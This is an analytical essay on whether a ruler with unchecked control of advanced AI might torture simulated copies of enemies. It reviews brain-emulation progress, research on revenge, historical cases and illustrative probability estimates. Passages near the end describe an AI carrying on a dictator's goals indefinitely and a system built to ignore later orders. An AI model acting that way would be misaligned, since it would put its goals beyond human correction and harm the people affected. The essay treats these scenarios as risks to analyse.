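The prisoner in the imagined cell was simulated from a scan of a living rival's brain. If the rival had already died, the ruler might order a reconstruction. A ruler who wanted to pressure an enemy abroad might simulate one of the enemy's relatives. Someone who hated a whole class or religion might not need a particular person, because engineers could invent a typical member of it.

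| Victim | What the ruler would need | How far the technology had come by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A living enemy | The enemy in custody, a scan of the whole brain and a working model of its neurons | Researchers have mapped whole fly brains, but not a mouse or human brain |
| A dead enemy | Plenty of records, or a brain that someone preserved soon after death | Language models can imitate a writer's style and opinions but make up what the records leave out |
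| A relative | The same as for an enemy, dead or alive | The same as for an enemy |
| An invented stand-in | No information about any particular person | AI characters can hold a conversation, but nobody has built a brain model that behaves like a human being |

### Scanning a living enemy

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match what a brain does, from an emulation, which has to do it for the same internal reasons. A punishment simulation could use either kind of program. The report divides the work of emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring and building a model from both. All three have advanced a great deal since 2008, but nobody has yet recorded every signal from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

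The fruit fly is the most advanced case. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walked and groomed itself, controlled by a software replica of 139,255 neurons, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The replica cannot form memories. Later that year, researchers released a wiring map of a male fly's nervous system, and people online connected the map to video games such as *Doom* and *Minecraft*.

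The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber*, examined the code behind some of these demonstrations. Most did not run from the fly's senses through its wiring to its movements. One, in which a fly seemed to play a rhythm game, had been trained so heavily on a single track that it hardly used what the fly could see. A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but omits their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell.

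Human brains are much further off. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons describes a 2024 model from Fudan University in China as the closest thing so far. It had all 86 billion neurons and ran on 14,000 GPUs, the processors that run most AI. It worked at 1/120 of normal speed, so the roughly five minutes of brain activity it simulated would take ten hours. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The model was not a copy of him in any useful sense, because the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells and each neuron had only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections.

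Schons thinks a true emulation would need at least a wiring diagram, some non-neuron cells and hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all of these. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that full emulations of a fly and a young zebrafish are three to eight years away, and that a human emulation is a few decades away.

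Advanced AI could shorten this timeline considerably. The online memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) agrees that human emulation is decades away without artificial general intelligence, but estimates that it could follow about a year or more after such AI arrives. Six months would be very optimistic, because neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature and a team would have to test its methods on mice before risking a human brain. The shorter estimate matters more to the argument about punishment simulations, because that argument already assumes a ruler with extremely capable AI. The ruler might not have to pay for the research, since scientists want emulations for testing drugs and studying disease, and a regime could copy their methods.

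In the imagined case, the prisoner is scanned before being executed, but the scan itself would be fatal. Technicians would have to preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it up and photograph it at a resolution of roughly 15 billionths of a metre. According to the memo, even superintelligent AI is unlikely to find a way to do this to a living brain without damaging it.

The memo estimates that a state would need about 16,000 specialised microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers to scan one brain in a year. A rich regime could do that for a few hated rivals, but a single facility would need a thousand years to scan a thousand dissidents. Unless scanning became much cheaper, a regime that wanted to punish very large numbers would have to copy a few scanned people or invent stand-ins.

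Even if a scan succeeded, the emulation might not think or behave like the original person. According to the memo, small errors in the rules for how neurons change would alter its learning, emotions and personality, much as long-term drug use alters a person's. Larger errors could leave it "effectively drunk or insane". A ruler who wanted a proud rival to understand his defeat might therefore end up with an emulation incapable of understanding it.

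### Rebuilding the dead from records

A reconstruction needs no scanner, and a crude version is already possible. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

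Better AI could make the invented details more plausible without making them true. A diary contains far less information than its writer's brain, so many different people could have written the same diary. Video and testimony would narrow the possibilities, but much of what a person remembers leaves no record.

The choice of records is also a problem for a punishment simulation, because the secret police may hold the fullest file on an enemy. A simulated enemy reconstructed from the false confessions from S-21 would "remember" crimes that never happened and sincerely believe in his own guilt, because the regime had written that guilt into the records.

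A preserved brain would be a better source. Researchers already map brains after death, once chemicals have fixed the tissue. A regime that reached the body quickly might therefore still obtain a scan. If the enemy had been buried or cremated years earlier, it would have only the records.

Invented stand-ins don't have to be accurate because they have no original to match. They may also become possible sooner than copies of particular people. According to the memo, current forecasts for human emulation describe a generic brain, not one that preserves anybody's personality.

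### What each motive requires

A ruler acts on what he believes about the simulated person, whether or not he is right. The table therefore shows what he would have to believe for each motive to lead him to build a punishment simulation.

| Motive | Must the ruler believe it suffers? | Must the ruler believe it is the enemy? | What else the motive requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | No | No | Living people who believe in the punishment and fear it |
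| Extortion | No | No | Someone who cares what happens to the copy |
| Revenge | Usually | Usually, though someone close to the enemy may do | A victim who understands why the punishment is happening |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | Guilt, and suffering in proportion to it |
| Fanatical hatred | Probably | No, any member of the hated group may do | A victim who seems to belong to the group |
| Sadism | Perhaps not | No | Convincing reactions |

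Deterrence requires the least because it might not need a real simulation. An AI-made film of an "uploaded" rebel begging for mercy might be enough. The threat would frighten people who thought death would put them beyond the regime's reach. In an ordinary prison, guards might eventually reveal that the story was false. But if AI ran the whole facility, there would be no human witnesses to reveal whether the simulation was real.

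Extortion is harder to fake because the target has a reason to check. Suppose a regime told an exile that it was tormenting a copy of her dead brother and would stop if she came home. She could ask the copy about something only she and her brother knew. An emulation might answer correctly, while a reconstruction would have to guess. Even so, she might be frightened enough to go home without being certain, and the regime would need to run the copy only long enough to persuade her.

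The important question about revenge is whether the avenger wants to make the offender suffer or to teach him something. *What makes revenge satisfactory* (Gollwitzer and Denzler, 2009) tested these two possibilities in the laboratory. The experiment varied whether the offender suffered through the participant's revenge or through bad luck, and whether he seemed to understand why he had suffered. Participants then did a word-recognition task that measured how readily aggressive words came to mind. The task is based on the idea that an unsatisfied wish keeps related words in mind, so aggressive words should come to mind less readily for satisfied avengers.

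The participants seemed most satisfied when they had taken revenge and the offender had signalled that he understood it. Seeing him suffer from bad luck did not have the same effect. The economist Adam Smith had reached a similar conclusion long before. *What makes revenge sweet* (Jarrett, 2011) quotes his remark that revenge is "always imperfect" unless the offender gains a better sense of the wrong he did.

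Jarrett describes studies by Gollwitzer and colleagues that tricked students into thinking a fellow student had treated them unfairly. These studies are thin evidence about dictators, because the measure was indirect and the offences were small. Other research suggests that the target's suffering can be satisfying in itself. The science news service idw reports work by the psychologists Eder and Mitschke showing that people can enjoy seeing the target of their revenge suffer, and that the target's visible reactions affect how people seeking revenge behave. It also describes a study in which people who wanted revenge felt even better when nobody was punished.

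If it does matter that the victim understands why they are being punished, some copies would satisfy a vengeful ruler better than others. A good emulation of a living enemy would remember the offence. A reconstruction could claim to remember it, and might recite the details correctly from the file. An invented stand-in would know only what the engineers had told it. The copy would also need to form lasting memories, since a program that retained nothing for more than a few minutes would keep forgetting the reason for its punishment.

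Revenge on a relative or another substitute can also be satisfying in some cases. *What makes displaced revenge taste sweet* (Sjöström, Magraw-Mickelson and Gollwitzer, 2018) studied people who took revenge on another member of the offender's group. They were most satisfied when both the original offender and the substitute understood the reason for the revenge. They got no satisfaction when the offender had left the group or the group no longer existed. People were also more inclined to take revenge on members of a close-knit group, apparently because they expected the message to reach the offender. According to Scientific American, avengers had a stronger sense of justice when the substitute had closer ties to the offender.

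These results suggest that a simulated relative would satisfy a vengeful ruler most while the real enemy was alive and knew about it. After the enemy died, nobody would be left to receive the message, so to be satisfied, the ruler would need to regard the copy as the enemy rather than a substitute.

Sadists may need only a victim who seems to be in pain. If so, an AI character that screamed and pleaded convincingly would be enough and would cost far less than an emulation. But if sadists care whether a victim really suffers, as some experiments suggest, a sadistic ruler might enjoy the character at first and then lose interest after remembering that it was only an AI character.

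Retribution is the most demanding motive, because justice requires that the guilty person suffer. In the survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, 7% to 23% of respondents, depending on the country, consistently said they would create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", which comes close to describing a punishment simulation. But the survey question was about people who feel pain, and it did not cover whether a copy of a guilty person would count as one.

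### What simulation would change

The philosopher Rebecca Roache, in *Enhanced punishment* (2013), considered how technology could lengthen punishment. She wrote it on the day the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old British boy, received life sentences for murdering him after months of starvation and beatings. The thirty-year minimum term seemed to her almost laughably inadequate. She raised the possibility of uploading a criminal's mind and running it a million times faster than normal, so that it could serve a 1,000-year sentence in eight and a half hours.

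Roache imagined a sentence that would end, after which the criminal would spend a few hours, or several hundred subjective years, in treatment and rehabilitation. A vengeful ruler could use the same technology without setting an end date. In March 2014 Roache added a note saying that she did not advocate the punishments she had described.

A body eventually dies, but operators could keep restarting a simulated prisoner from a saved copy, even one made before the prisoner got used to the punishment. Each restart would also erase the prisoner's memories since that copy was saved, so a ruler who wanted an enemy to remember centuries of punishment could not keep restarting from an early copy.

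Simulation could also remove the human staff, who might refuse orders or tell others what was happening. Roache pointed out that prisons have to keep prisoners fairly content for the sake of their guards, and that robot officers would remove this limit. One commenter replied that many prisons, past and present, have been extremely cruel despite their human staff. S-21 is a clear example, so human guards are at best a weak protection against cruelty.

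The same commenter noted that whips, racks and starvation are old technologies, and that anyone willing to inflict that much suffering doesn't need an upload. This is a good reason to doubt that simulation would make rulers crueller. But it would matter to someone who wanted to make victims suffer for longer, or to have more of them, than is possible with physical bodies.

To see what copying and speed could do, suppose, purely for illustration, that a ruler ran 10,000 copies of one enemy at 1,000 times normal speed. In one calendar year, the copies would together live through 10 million years:

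10,000 copies × 1,000 years per copy = 10,000,000 years

Nothing like this is possible with current hardware. The memo estimates that running one human emulation at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a common AI chip, or their equivalent. At its central figure of 20,000 chips per emulation, the 10,000 copies would need 200 million chips even without any speed-up. That is twice the total AI computing power the memo projects the world will have at the end of 2027.

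Copying the file may be cheap, but running each emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. Running one simulated prisoner for a year would cost the equivalent of a little over 1% of North Korea's annual output, and running about 85 would take all of it.

Communication between machines separately limits how fast an emulation can run. An emulation advances in steps of a ten-thousandth of a second, and all its chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. At 1,000 times normal speed, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, but a single exchange of signals between machines takes about one microsecond. The practical maximum, according to the memo, is about five times normal speed. At that rate, one copy would live through five years in a calendar year, and 10,000 copies would together live through 50,000 years, compared with 10 million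 at 1,000 times normal speed.

Future hardware or better methods could relax these limits. The memo cites Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a computer could match the brain's mental work with roughly a thousandth of the computation that a detailed biological model needs. Engineers might also train a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. The memo's author guesses that this could work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but is much less confident about months or years. Such an imitation could be enough for a ruler who wanted only convincing reactions, but it would be less suitable for one who wanted a particular person to serve a thousand-year sentence.

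Running the simulation faster would serve only some motives for punishment. At 1,000 times normal speed, a one-minute visit from the ruler would last nearly 17 hours for the prisoner, and the two could not hold a conversation. Anyone who wanted to watch the prisoner suffer or apologize would have to slow the simulation to human speed. Extreme speed would appeal mainly to a retributivist or fanatic who cared about the total amount of suffering, including suffering no one would ever see.

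### Would the copy feel anything?

Nobody knows whether a digital mind could feel pain. Some philosophers think feeling depends on how the parts of a mind interact, so a complete emulation would feel what the original felt. Others think it depends on living tissue. Schons writes that scientists do not yet understand how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness. Hearing an emulation cry out would not settle the question, because it would cry out whether or not it felt pain.

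Mineault says flatly that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. Those models leave out so much that he has good reason to doubt they feel anything. That reason would not apply to a human emulation that included everything the fly models omit.

Even a ruler who was sure that the copy felt nothing could still use it for deterrence or extortion, because these depend on what other people believe, and those people do not have to be certain. A father who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that a copy of his daughter could feel might still do what the regime asked. Sadism would remain a motive only for rulers who are satisfied with convincing reactions. Retribution would no longer be a motive, because on a retributivist's own principles, a program that cannot suffer cannot be punished for a crime. Revenge would lose most of its point too, since a copy that feels nothing may not understand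 anything either.

The ruler could be wrong about whether emulations feel. One who mistakenly believed that they do would spend a fortune on punishment that nobody felt. Mistakenly believing that they don't would be worse, because the ruler might run real emulations just to make a threat look authentic, and cause enormous suffering without wanting to.

### Would it be the same person?

Even if the copy could feel, it might not be the person who committed the offence. Roache wrote that before anyone could use uploading as a punishment, we would have to be sure that it transferred the criminal to a computer, rather than killing the criminal or just copying their brain activity. She seriously doubted that philosophers would ever settle this well enough.

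An emulation would have the enemy's memories and would probably insist that it was the enemy. Someone who thinks that memory and character determine identity might agree. But if the ruler runs 10,000 copies, they cannot all be one individual in the ordinary sense, since one may be screaming while another is asleep. A reconstruction has a much weaker claim to be the enemy, because some of its memories are invented.

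Copying also creates a problem for retributivists who believe punishment should be proportionate. If an offence deserves 1,000 years of suffering, one copy could serve the whole sentence, and punishing 9,999 more would be unjust even if every copy were guilty. Only someone who thought the enemy deserved unlimited suffering, as a fanatic might, would have a reason to keep making copies.

A retributivist who doubted that the copy was the offender would also do better with life extension, the first technology Roache discussed, which could keep the original offender alive in prison for centuries. It would leave no doubt about who was being punished or whether that person could feel. It would also avoid destroying the offender's brain, though the ruler would have only one victim per offender.

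The other motives depend less on whether the copy is the same person as the original. A sadist does not need a particular victim, and someone who hates an entire group can be satisfied with an invented member of it. Extortion works if the target cares about the copy for its own sake, as people care about strangers in pain. Deterrence is less secure because a dissident who thinks "that would not be me" has less to fear, although many people would still find the threat horrifying.

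Doubts about whether an emulation can feel, and whether it can be the same person as the original, are weakest for a ruler who has uploaded himself. Althaus and Baumann imagined a dictator who used uploading to escape death. Such a ruler would not expect to survive unless he already believed both were possible, so he would find it hard to deny that a similar scan of his enemy was his enemy.

### A prisoner or a puppet

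The ruler might also see the copy as a puppet, whatever philosophers concluded. His engineers would have built it and could pause it, edit its memories or make it apologise on command, so its apology would mean much less than one he didn't control.

Public reactions to the virtual flies varied in a similar way, though the software was much the same. Mineault reports that one person on Reddit suggested people were torturing the fly, while others had it trading cryptocurrency. Human copies would look and sound far more like people, so more viewers would probably sympathise with them, but a ruler who knew how they worked might find them easier to dismiss.

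A puppet would still be useful for deterrence and extortion if the audience took it for a person. Some sadists might play with it as they would with a violent video game. But the experiments suggest that avengers want the offender to come to understand the offence himself, and a puppet could only act out an understanding that someone else had written. A ruler who was used to reading confessions scripted by his own officials, as Stalin was, might still accept a scripted apology from a copy.

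## Would a ruler who had won still punish?

A ruler who could run copies of his enemies, and who accepted the copies as his enemies, might still not punish them. By then he would have won, and his rivals would be dead or helpless. The argument's last premise is that he would still want to punish them after winning and that nothing would effectively restrain him. There are at least four reasons to doubt this, though none is decisive.

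### Terror after victory

Much past cruelty was useful to the people who ordered it. Stalin's police tortured prisoners for names, and North Korea jailed families so that nobody would dare to oppose the leader. A ruler whose AI watches everyone and whose soldiers are machines doesn't need more names and has little reason to frighten anyone. If he had used terror only for these purposes, he could stop.

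The psychologist Michael McCullough similarly argues in *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015) that the purpose of revenge is deterrence, and he hopes that institutions can find other ways to satisfy the urge. If he is right, a ruler whom nobody can threaten would have less reason to take revenge, because there would be nobody left to deter.

But people can keep wanting something after it has stopped being useful. A taste for sugar probably helped our ancestors survive, and we still have it now that food is plentiful. McCullough himself writes that successful revenge can be as exhilarating as winning the Super Bowl, and a ruler who was in no danger could still enjoy that feeling. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) summarises earlier studies of how people punish offences against others. The studies found that people mostly tried to give offenders what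 they deserved, with little sign that they were trying to deter crime or keep dangerous people off the streets.

Total security would therefore remove a calculating ruler's main reason for cruelty, but not a sadist's or a fanatic's.

A ruler may also never feel secure. Mao had governed China for almost 17 years when he launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within his own party and society. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites it as an example of a "purity spiral", in which followers compete to prove their loyalty through increasingly extreme measures. In a future spiral, someone who proposed only executing an enemy might look like a traitor next to those demanding eternal torture. The definition of an enemy could also keep widening, so the regime would always have more people to punish.

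Althaus and colleagues admit that this scenario is far-fetched. It also depends on followers who stand to gain by outdoing one another. A ruler with obedient AI wouldn't need followers, although he might like having them.

### When kindness costs almost nothing

Past rulers usually had to give something up to be generous, since grain given to the poor couldn't feed the army. One hopeful view in online discussions of AI is that this trade-off could almost disappear. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence could tell it to make everyone's life better, then choose from the plans it proposed. He would give up almost nothing, and people would see him as a hero. On this view, even a rather selfish ruler would do it if he had slightly more goodwill than malice. No ruler has ever been in that position, because even the most powerful have had to worry about being overthrown and dying.

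People who hold this view don't claim that it covers everyone. One guess is that empathy outweighs sadism in 99% of people, but only in about 95% of those who control projects to build human-level AI. That guess leaves out dictatorships, where sadists might be more likely to win.

A larger problem is that cruelty would also require few resources. A ruler could be generous to almost everyone and merciless to a few. If he had enough computers for ten billion digital people and gave all but one in a million of them a wonderful life, there would still be 10,000 prisoners.

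A ruler's average goodwill is therefore weak evidence of what he would do to the people he hates most. In a six-country survey, Althaus and colleagues asked participants what proportion of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. More than half said 1% or more, and a quarter said 7% or more. One per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people. Many of the participants who gave these answers presumably wish most of humanity well. However, the analysis included only the 1,084 of 3,082 respondents who met the inclusion criteria, and some of them may have moved the slider without much thought.

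A ruler who had won could be kind while giving up little. That is still a good reason for optimism about everyone he doesn't hate, and it would remove cruelty that comes from competition for land, food or money, but it doesn't protect his enemies.

### An experiment on disappointing revenge

Revenge may also be less satisfying than people expect. Carlsmith and colleagues had 48 students play an investment game, supposedly in groups of four. In each round, players chose how much money to put into a common pot, which grew by 40% before being split equally. The group earned the most if everyone contributed, but each player could earn more by holding back while the others contributed.

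Software controlled the other three players. One of them urged everyone to cooperate and then stopped cooperating. By the end, that player had made $5.59, while the students had made an average of $2.51.

The researchers then let some of the students fine her. Each five cents a student spent took 15 cents from her. A second group had no chance to fine her, and a third only predicted how they would feel if they fined her. The researchers excluded three students who had themselves held back during the game, which left 15 in each group. Of the 15 who could fine her, 14 did.

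| Group | Mood (1 to 7, higher is better) | How much they were thinking about her ten minutes later (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Could punish her | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Could not punish her | 4.79 | 2.67 |
| Imagined punishing her | 4.53 (predicted) | Not compared |

The punishers were in a worse mood than the students who had no chance to punish. Just after the game, both groups were thinking about her a great deal. Ten minutes later, the punishers were still thinking about her, while the others had largely stopped. Yet every punisher believed they would have felt even worse if they had been unable to punish her.

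In a later experiment with 75 students, some saw another player impose the fine. Their average mood was 4.33, compared with 3.74 for those who could punish her themselves and 4.58 for those who never heard about any punishment. Watching the punishment did not improve their mood or clearly worsen it, since the gap between 4.33 and 4.58 was small enough to be chance.

I think a ruler who ordered an AI to torture someone would be more like the punishers than like someone watching. The punishers only entered a number on a computer, and giving an order to an AI is the same sort of decision. The ruler would be more like a spectator if the AI chose the victims itself, under a general instruction he had given years before.

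### What a disappointed ruler would do

A ruler might stop tormenting an old rival if he noticed that it was making him miserable, but the students did not notice this effect in themselves. Those who only imagined punishing her expected a harsher fine to go with a better mood (a correlation of 0.48), while among those who could really punish her, harsher fines went with a worse mood (−0.50). With 15 people in each group, neither correlation quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the difference between them did. A ruler who shared the students' mistake might conclude from his misery that he had not punished his enemy enough.

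Carlsmith and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a fellow student insulted people's essays, and some of them then hit a punching bag. Hitting the bag made them more aggressive towards the student afterwards, especially if they had imagined that the bag was the student. A simulated enemy would resemble the real one much more closely than a punching bag does, so punishing it might strengthen a ruler's anger instead of relieving it.

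These experiments differ greatly from a dictator's circumstances. The offence cost each student a few dollars at most, and the punishers could impose a fine only once, so it is unknown whether they would have done it again. The revenge was also rather weak. The offender still had about $4 after the average fine of $1.53, roughly twice what a typical punisher took home. She did not apologise or show that she understood why anyone had fined her, and such a response seems to be an important part of satisfying revenge. A ruler could ruin an enemy and make him beg for forgiveness, and might enjoy it more than the students enjoyed imposing a fine.

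Some rulers would never have expected to enjoy the punishment, so they would not be disappointed. A retributivist might dislike punishing but continue out of duty, as a judge might impose a sentence he finds unpleasant.

The punishment might also continue after the ruler grew bored with it, because a simulation could run until someone stopped it, and a ruler who had forgotten about his prisoners would not give the order. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that an AI could pursue a dictator's goals long after his death. Techniques such as digital error correction could keep those goals from changing. If one of the goals were to punish certain people forever, the punishment could continue even if nobody was still angry at them.

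Cost offers some protection against this. Even a bored ruler would probably notice the expense if one copy really cost $350 million a year to run, but he might not if computing became thousands of times cheaper.

### Changing a ruler's mind

People often become less vindictive when they think about what they are doing. Sapolsky, for example, would not want to act on his fantasy about Hitler. A ruler with no rivals and a greatly extended life would have more time to reflect than anyone has ever had, and an AI that could answer his questions.

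Althaus and colleagues point out that a fanatic may wish to be more devout and unwavering, rather than kinder or more open-minded. An AI that helped such a ruler live up to his ideals could make him crueller. They quote the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's remark that fanaticism is never stopped by conscience, "for it has pressed conscience into service".

Some ordinary people also refuse to follow the evidence. Althaus and colleagues cite research in which around 20% of people in Western societies did not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. In another survey, 30% of Americans said they would keep their religious beliefs if science contradicted them. In Pakistan, more than 90% said religion is always right in such conflicts. These answers concern beliefs about facts and don't show whether someone is cruel. A believer can reject evolution and still be merciful, and can come to emphasise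 mercy without giving up the religion.

Althaus and colleagues also think many fanatics can reform. They describe the followers of fanatical movements as often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, but the leaders as often malignant narcissists. This is discouraging because the leader would control the AI.

A ruler who is certain that he already knows the truth has no reason to reflect before he sets the AI's instructions. If he changed his mind later, he could normally give a new order. But a fanatic who feared that he or his successors might lose their resolve could design the system to ignore such orders.

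### Defeated enemies in China and North Korea

Some rulers have held defeated enemies long after those enemies stopped being a threat, so history offers a partial test of whether the wish to punish fades. In 1975, two communist governments treated such people very differently.

After Mao's side won the Chinese civil war in 1949, his government imprisoned captured Nationalist officers and officials as war criminals. It later also held Puyi, China's last emperor, who had been Japan's puppet ruler in Manchuria. The government made these prisoners study, work and write confessions. In December 1959 it pardoned Puyi and a first group of Nationalists, and Puyi went to work at a botanical garden in Beijing. In March 1975 it released the last of the war criminals, nearly 300 people.

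That same year, the North Korean police sent the Nampo prisoners, mostly descendants of landowners, to a camp. The state had taken the landowners' estates in 1946. Kim Il-sung had ruled the country since its founding, and the families had posed no serious threat to him for decades.

The main difference was probably whether an enemy's guilt could end. The Chinese authorities claimed they could remake people through re-education, so a repentant general was evidence of their success. Releasing him also signalled goodwill to the Nationalists who still governed Taiwan. In North Korea, prisoners could inherit guilt from their grandparents, and confessing could not clear them of it.

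Mao was not merciful to Liu Shaoqi, who had been China's head of state and Mao's expected successor until the Cultural Revolution, when Mao turned on him. Liu died in custody in 1969 after brutal treatment and poor medical care. Mao seems to have seen him as a dangerous rival, which the old generals no longer were. His treatment of both fits the idea that some rulers relent once their enemies are harmless.

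The North Korean case only partly counts against that idea. The police may have acted out of routine or excessive caution, without anyone wanting the prisoners to suffer. Neither ruler was as secure as one with an AI army might be, since each had a rival government nearby that claimed his territory. Two cases chosen for their contrast also can't show how often secure rulers relent.

### Published guesses

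Stephen Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, estimated the chance of a related danger, a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and lasts forever. He gave a 10% chance that some AI system will one day give its owner a decisive edge over everyone else, a 3% chance that the first state to have such a system is totalitarian or becomes so, and a 1% chance that such a state entrenches itself permanently. Multiplied together, these come to 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000.

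An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours article reported the economist Bryan Caplan's guess of a 5% risk of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years, more than 1,600 times Clare's figure. The article described the true risk as much lower than Caplan's guess.

Althaus responded to Clare's figure in an online comment. He agreed that one regime was very unlikely to control everything, but thought it could do enormous harm while controlling much less. He guessed that there is "perhaps even more than 1%" chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a non-trivial share of the future and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely. He noted that autocracies already produce perhaps 20% to 25% of world output, so a naive extrapolation would give them a similar share of the future if none of them reformed. But most autocracies are far from fanatical, and he added that he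 had not thought much about the probability.

His guess also covers other ways a regime could cause suffering, such as working digital minds to exhaustion or oppressing living people, so his probability for punishment simulations alone should be lower.

### Two illustrative chains

In the table below, I apply Clare's method for analyzing totalitarianism to punishment simulations. I chose the numbers only to show how the result depends on them. Each one is conditional on everything above it in the table having happened.

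| What has to happen | Higher chain | Lower chain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unchecked control of advanced AI | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| That person is malevolent or fanatical | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Copies of people that can feel are feasible | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The ruler chooses to punish them | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| All of these | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | 0.000003 (about 1 in 330,000) |

The higher result is more than 300 times the lower one, although no single number differs by more than a factor of ten. Someone who gives the two chains equal weight should average the results, which comes to about 1 in 2,000. The lower chain hardly affects this average, so anyone who takes the higher chain at all seriously can't dismiss the danger as a one-in-a-million event.

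None of these numbers is an estimate. Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup or emulated a human brain, so there are no past cases to show what either leads to or how often. The evidence on rulers' personalities is too poor to say whether 0.05 or 0.2 is closer to the truth, and philosophers disagree about whether a digital mind could feel. The true probability could lie outside the range of the two chains.

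The steps are not independent either. The second row should use the share of malevolent people among those who have gained unchecked control of AI, not their share of the general population. If ruthlessness helps people seize power, the first share will be higher. AI capable enough to keep a ruler in power could also speed up the research needed to copy a brain, so the first step makes the third more likely. Other connections make punishment less likely. For example, a reckless usurper may skip safety precautions and lose control of the AI before he can punish anybody.

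The table also assumes only one ruler, but a world divided among several powers would have more chances of producing one who punishes. Suppose ten people each had unchecked control of their own territory, and the other numbers in the higher chain applied to each of them separately. Each would have a 2% chance of being malevolent or fanatical and choosing to punish (0.2 × 0.1), so the chance that at least one would is about 18%. Copies that can feel are either feasible for all ten or for none, so that factor halves the total only once, to about 9%. Most of these rulers would have fewer computers than a ruler of the whole world, which would limit the number of victims.

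In another respect, the table makes the danger look too large. A ruler who punished one copy for an afternoon and then lost interest would meet the conditions in every row. A suffering risk would also require an enormous number of victims or an enormous duration, and probably both, so its probability must be lower than the table's totals.

### Small chances of vast suffering

Some people still take such small probabilities seriously because of how much suffering would be involved. They multiply the chance of an outcome by its size, which gives its expected value. Suppose a ruler ran 10,000 copies at five times normal speed for a century:

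10,000 copies × 5 × 100 years = 5,000,000 years of suffering

The expected suffering is 5,000 years at a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 15 years at 3 in 1,000,000. Althaus and colleagues consider far larger outcomes, in which fanatics control part of the universe. Even the lower probability would then give a huge amount of expected suffering.

Giving weight to unlikely disasters is normal. Engineers design some dams to withstand floods that they expect less than once in 1,000 years. But engineers have rainfall records and can test their models, whereas the probabilities in the table are invented. Imagined catastrophes also have no obvious limit to how bad they can be. Someone could make the scenario above a thousand times worse by adding more copies, and its expected suffering would rise a thousandfold without any new evidence that it might happen. A person who always followed the largest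 expected value might devote everything to whichever scenario had the most extreme numbers.

One can reject that kind of reasoning without treating every small chance as zero. 80,000 Hours takes the distant future very seriously, but it ranks permanent totalitarianism somewhat below its highest priorities because several unlikely things would have to happen first.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the precaution. Protecting AI models from theft and making coups harder would be worthwhile even if nobody ever simulated a prisoner. A rule against scanning the brains of executed prisoners would be harder to justify without giving some weight to these small probabilities, but it might have few downsides.
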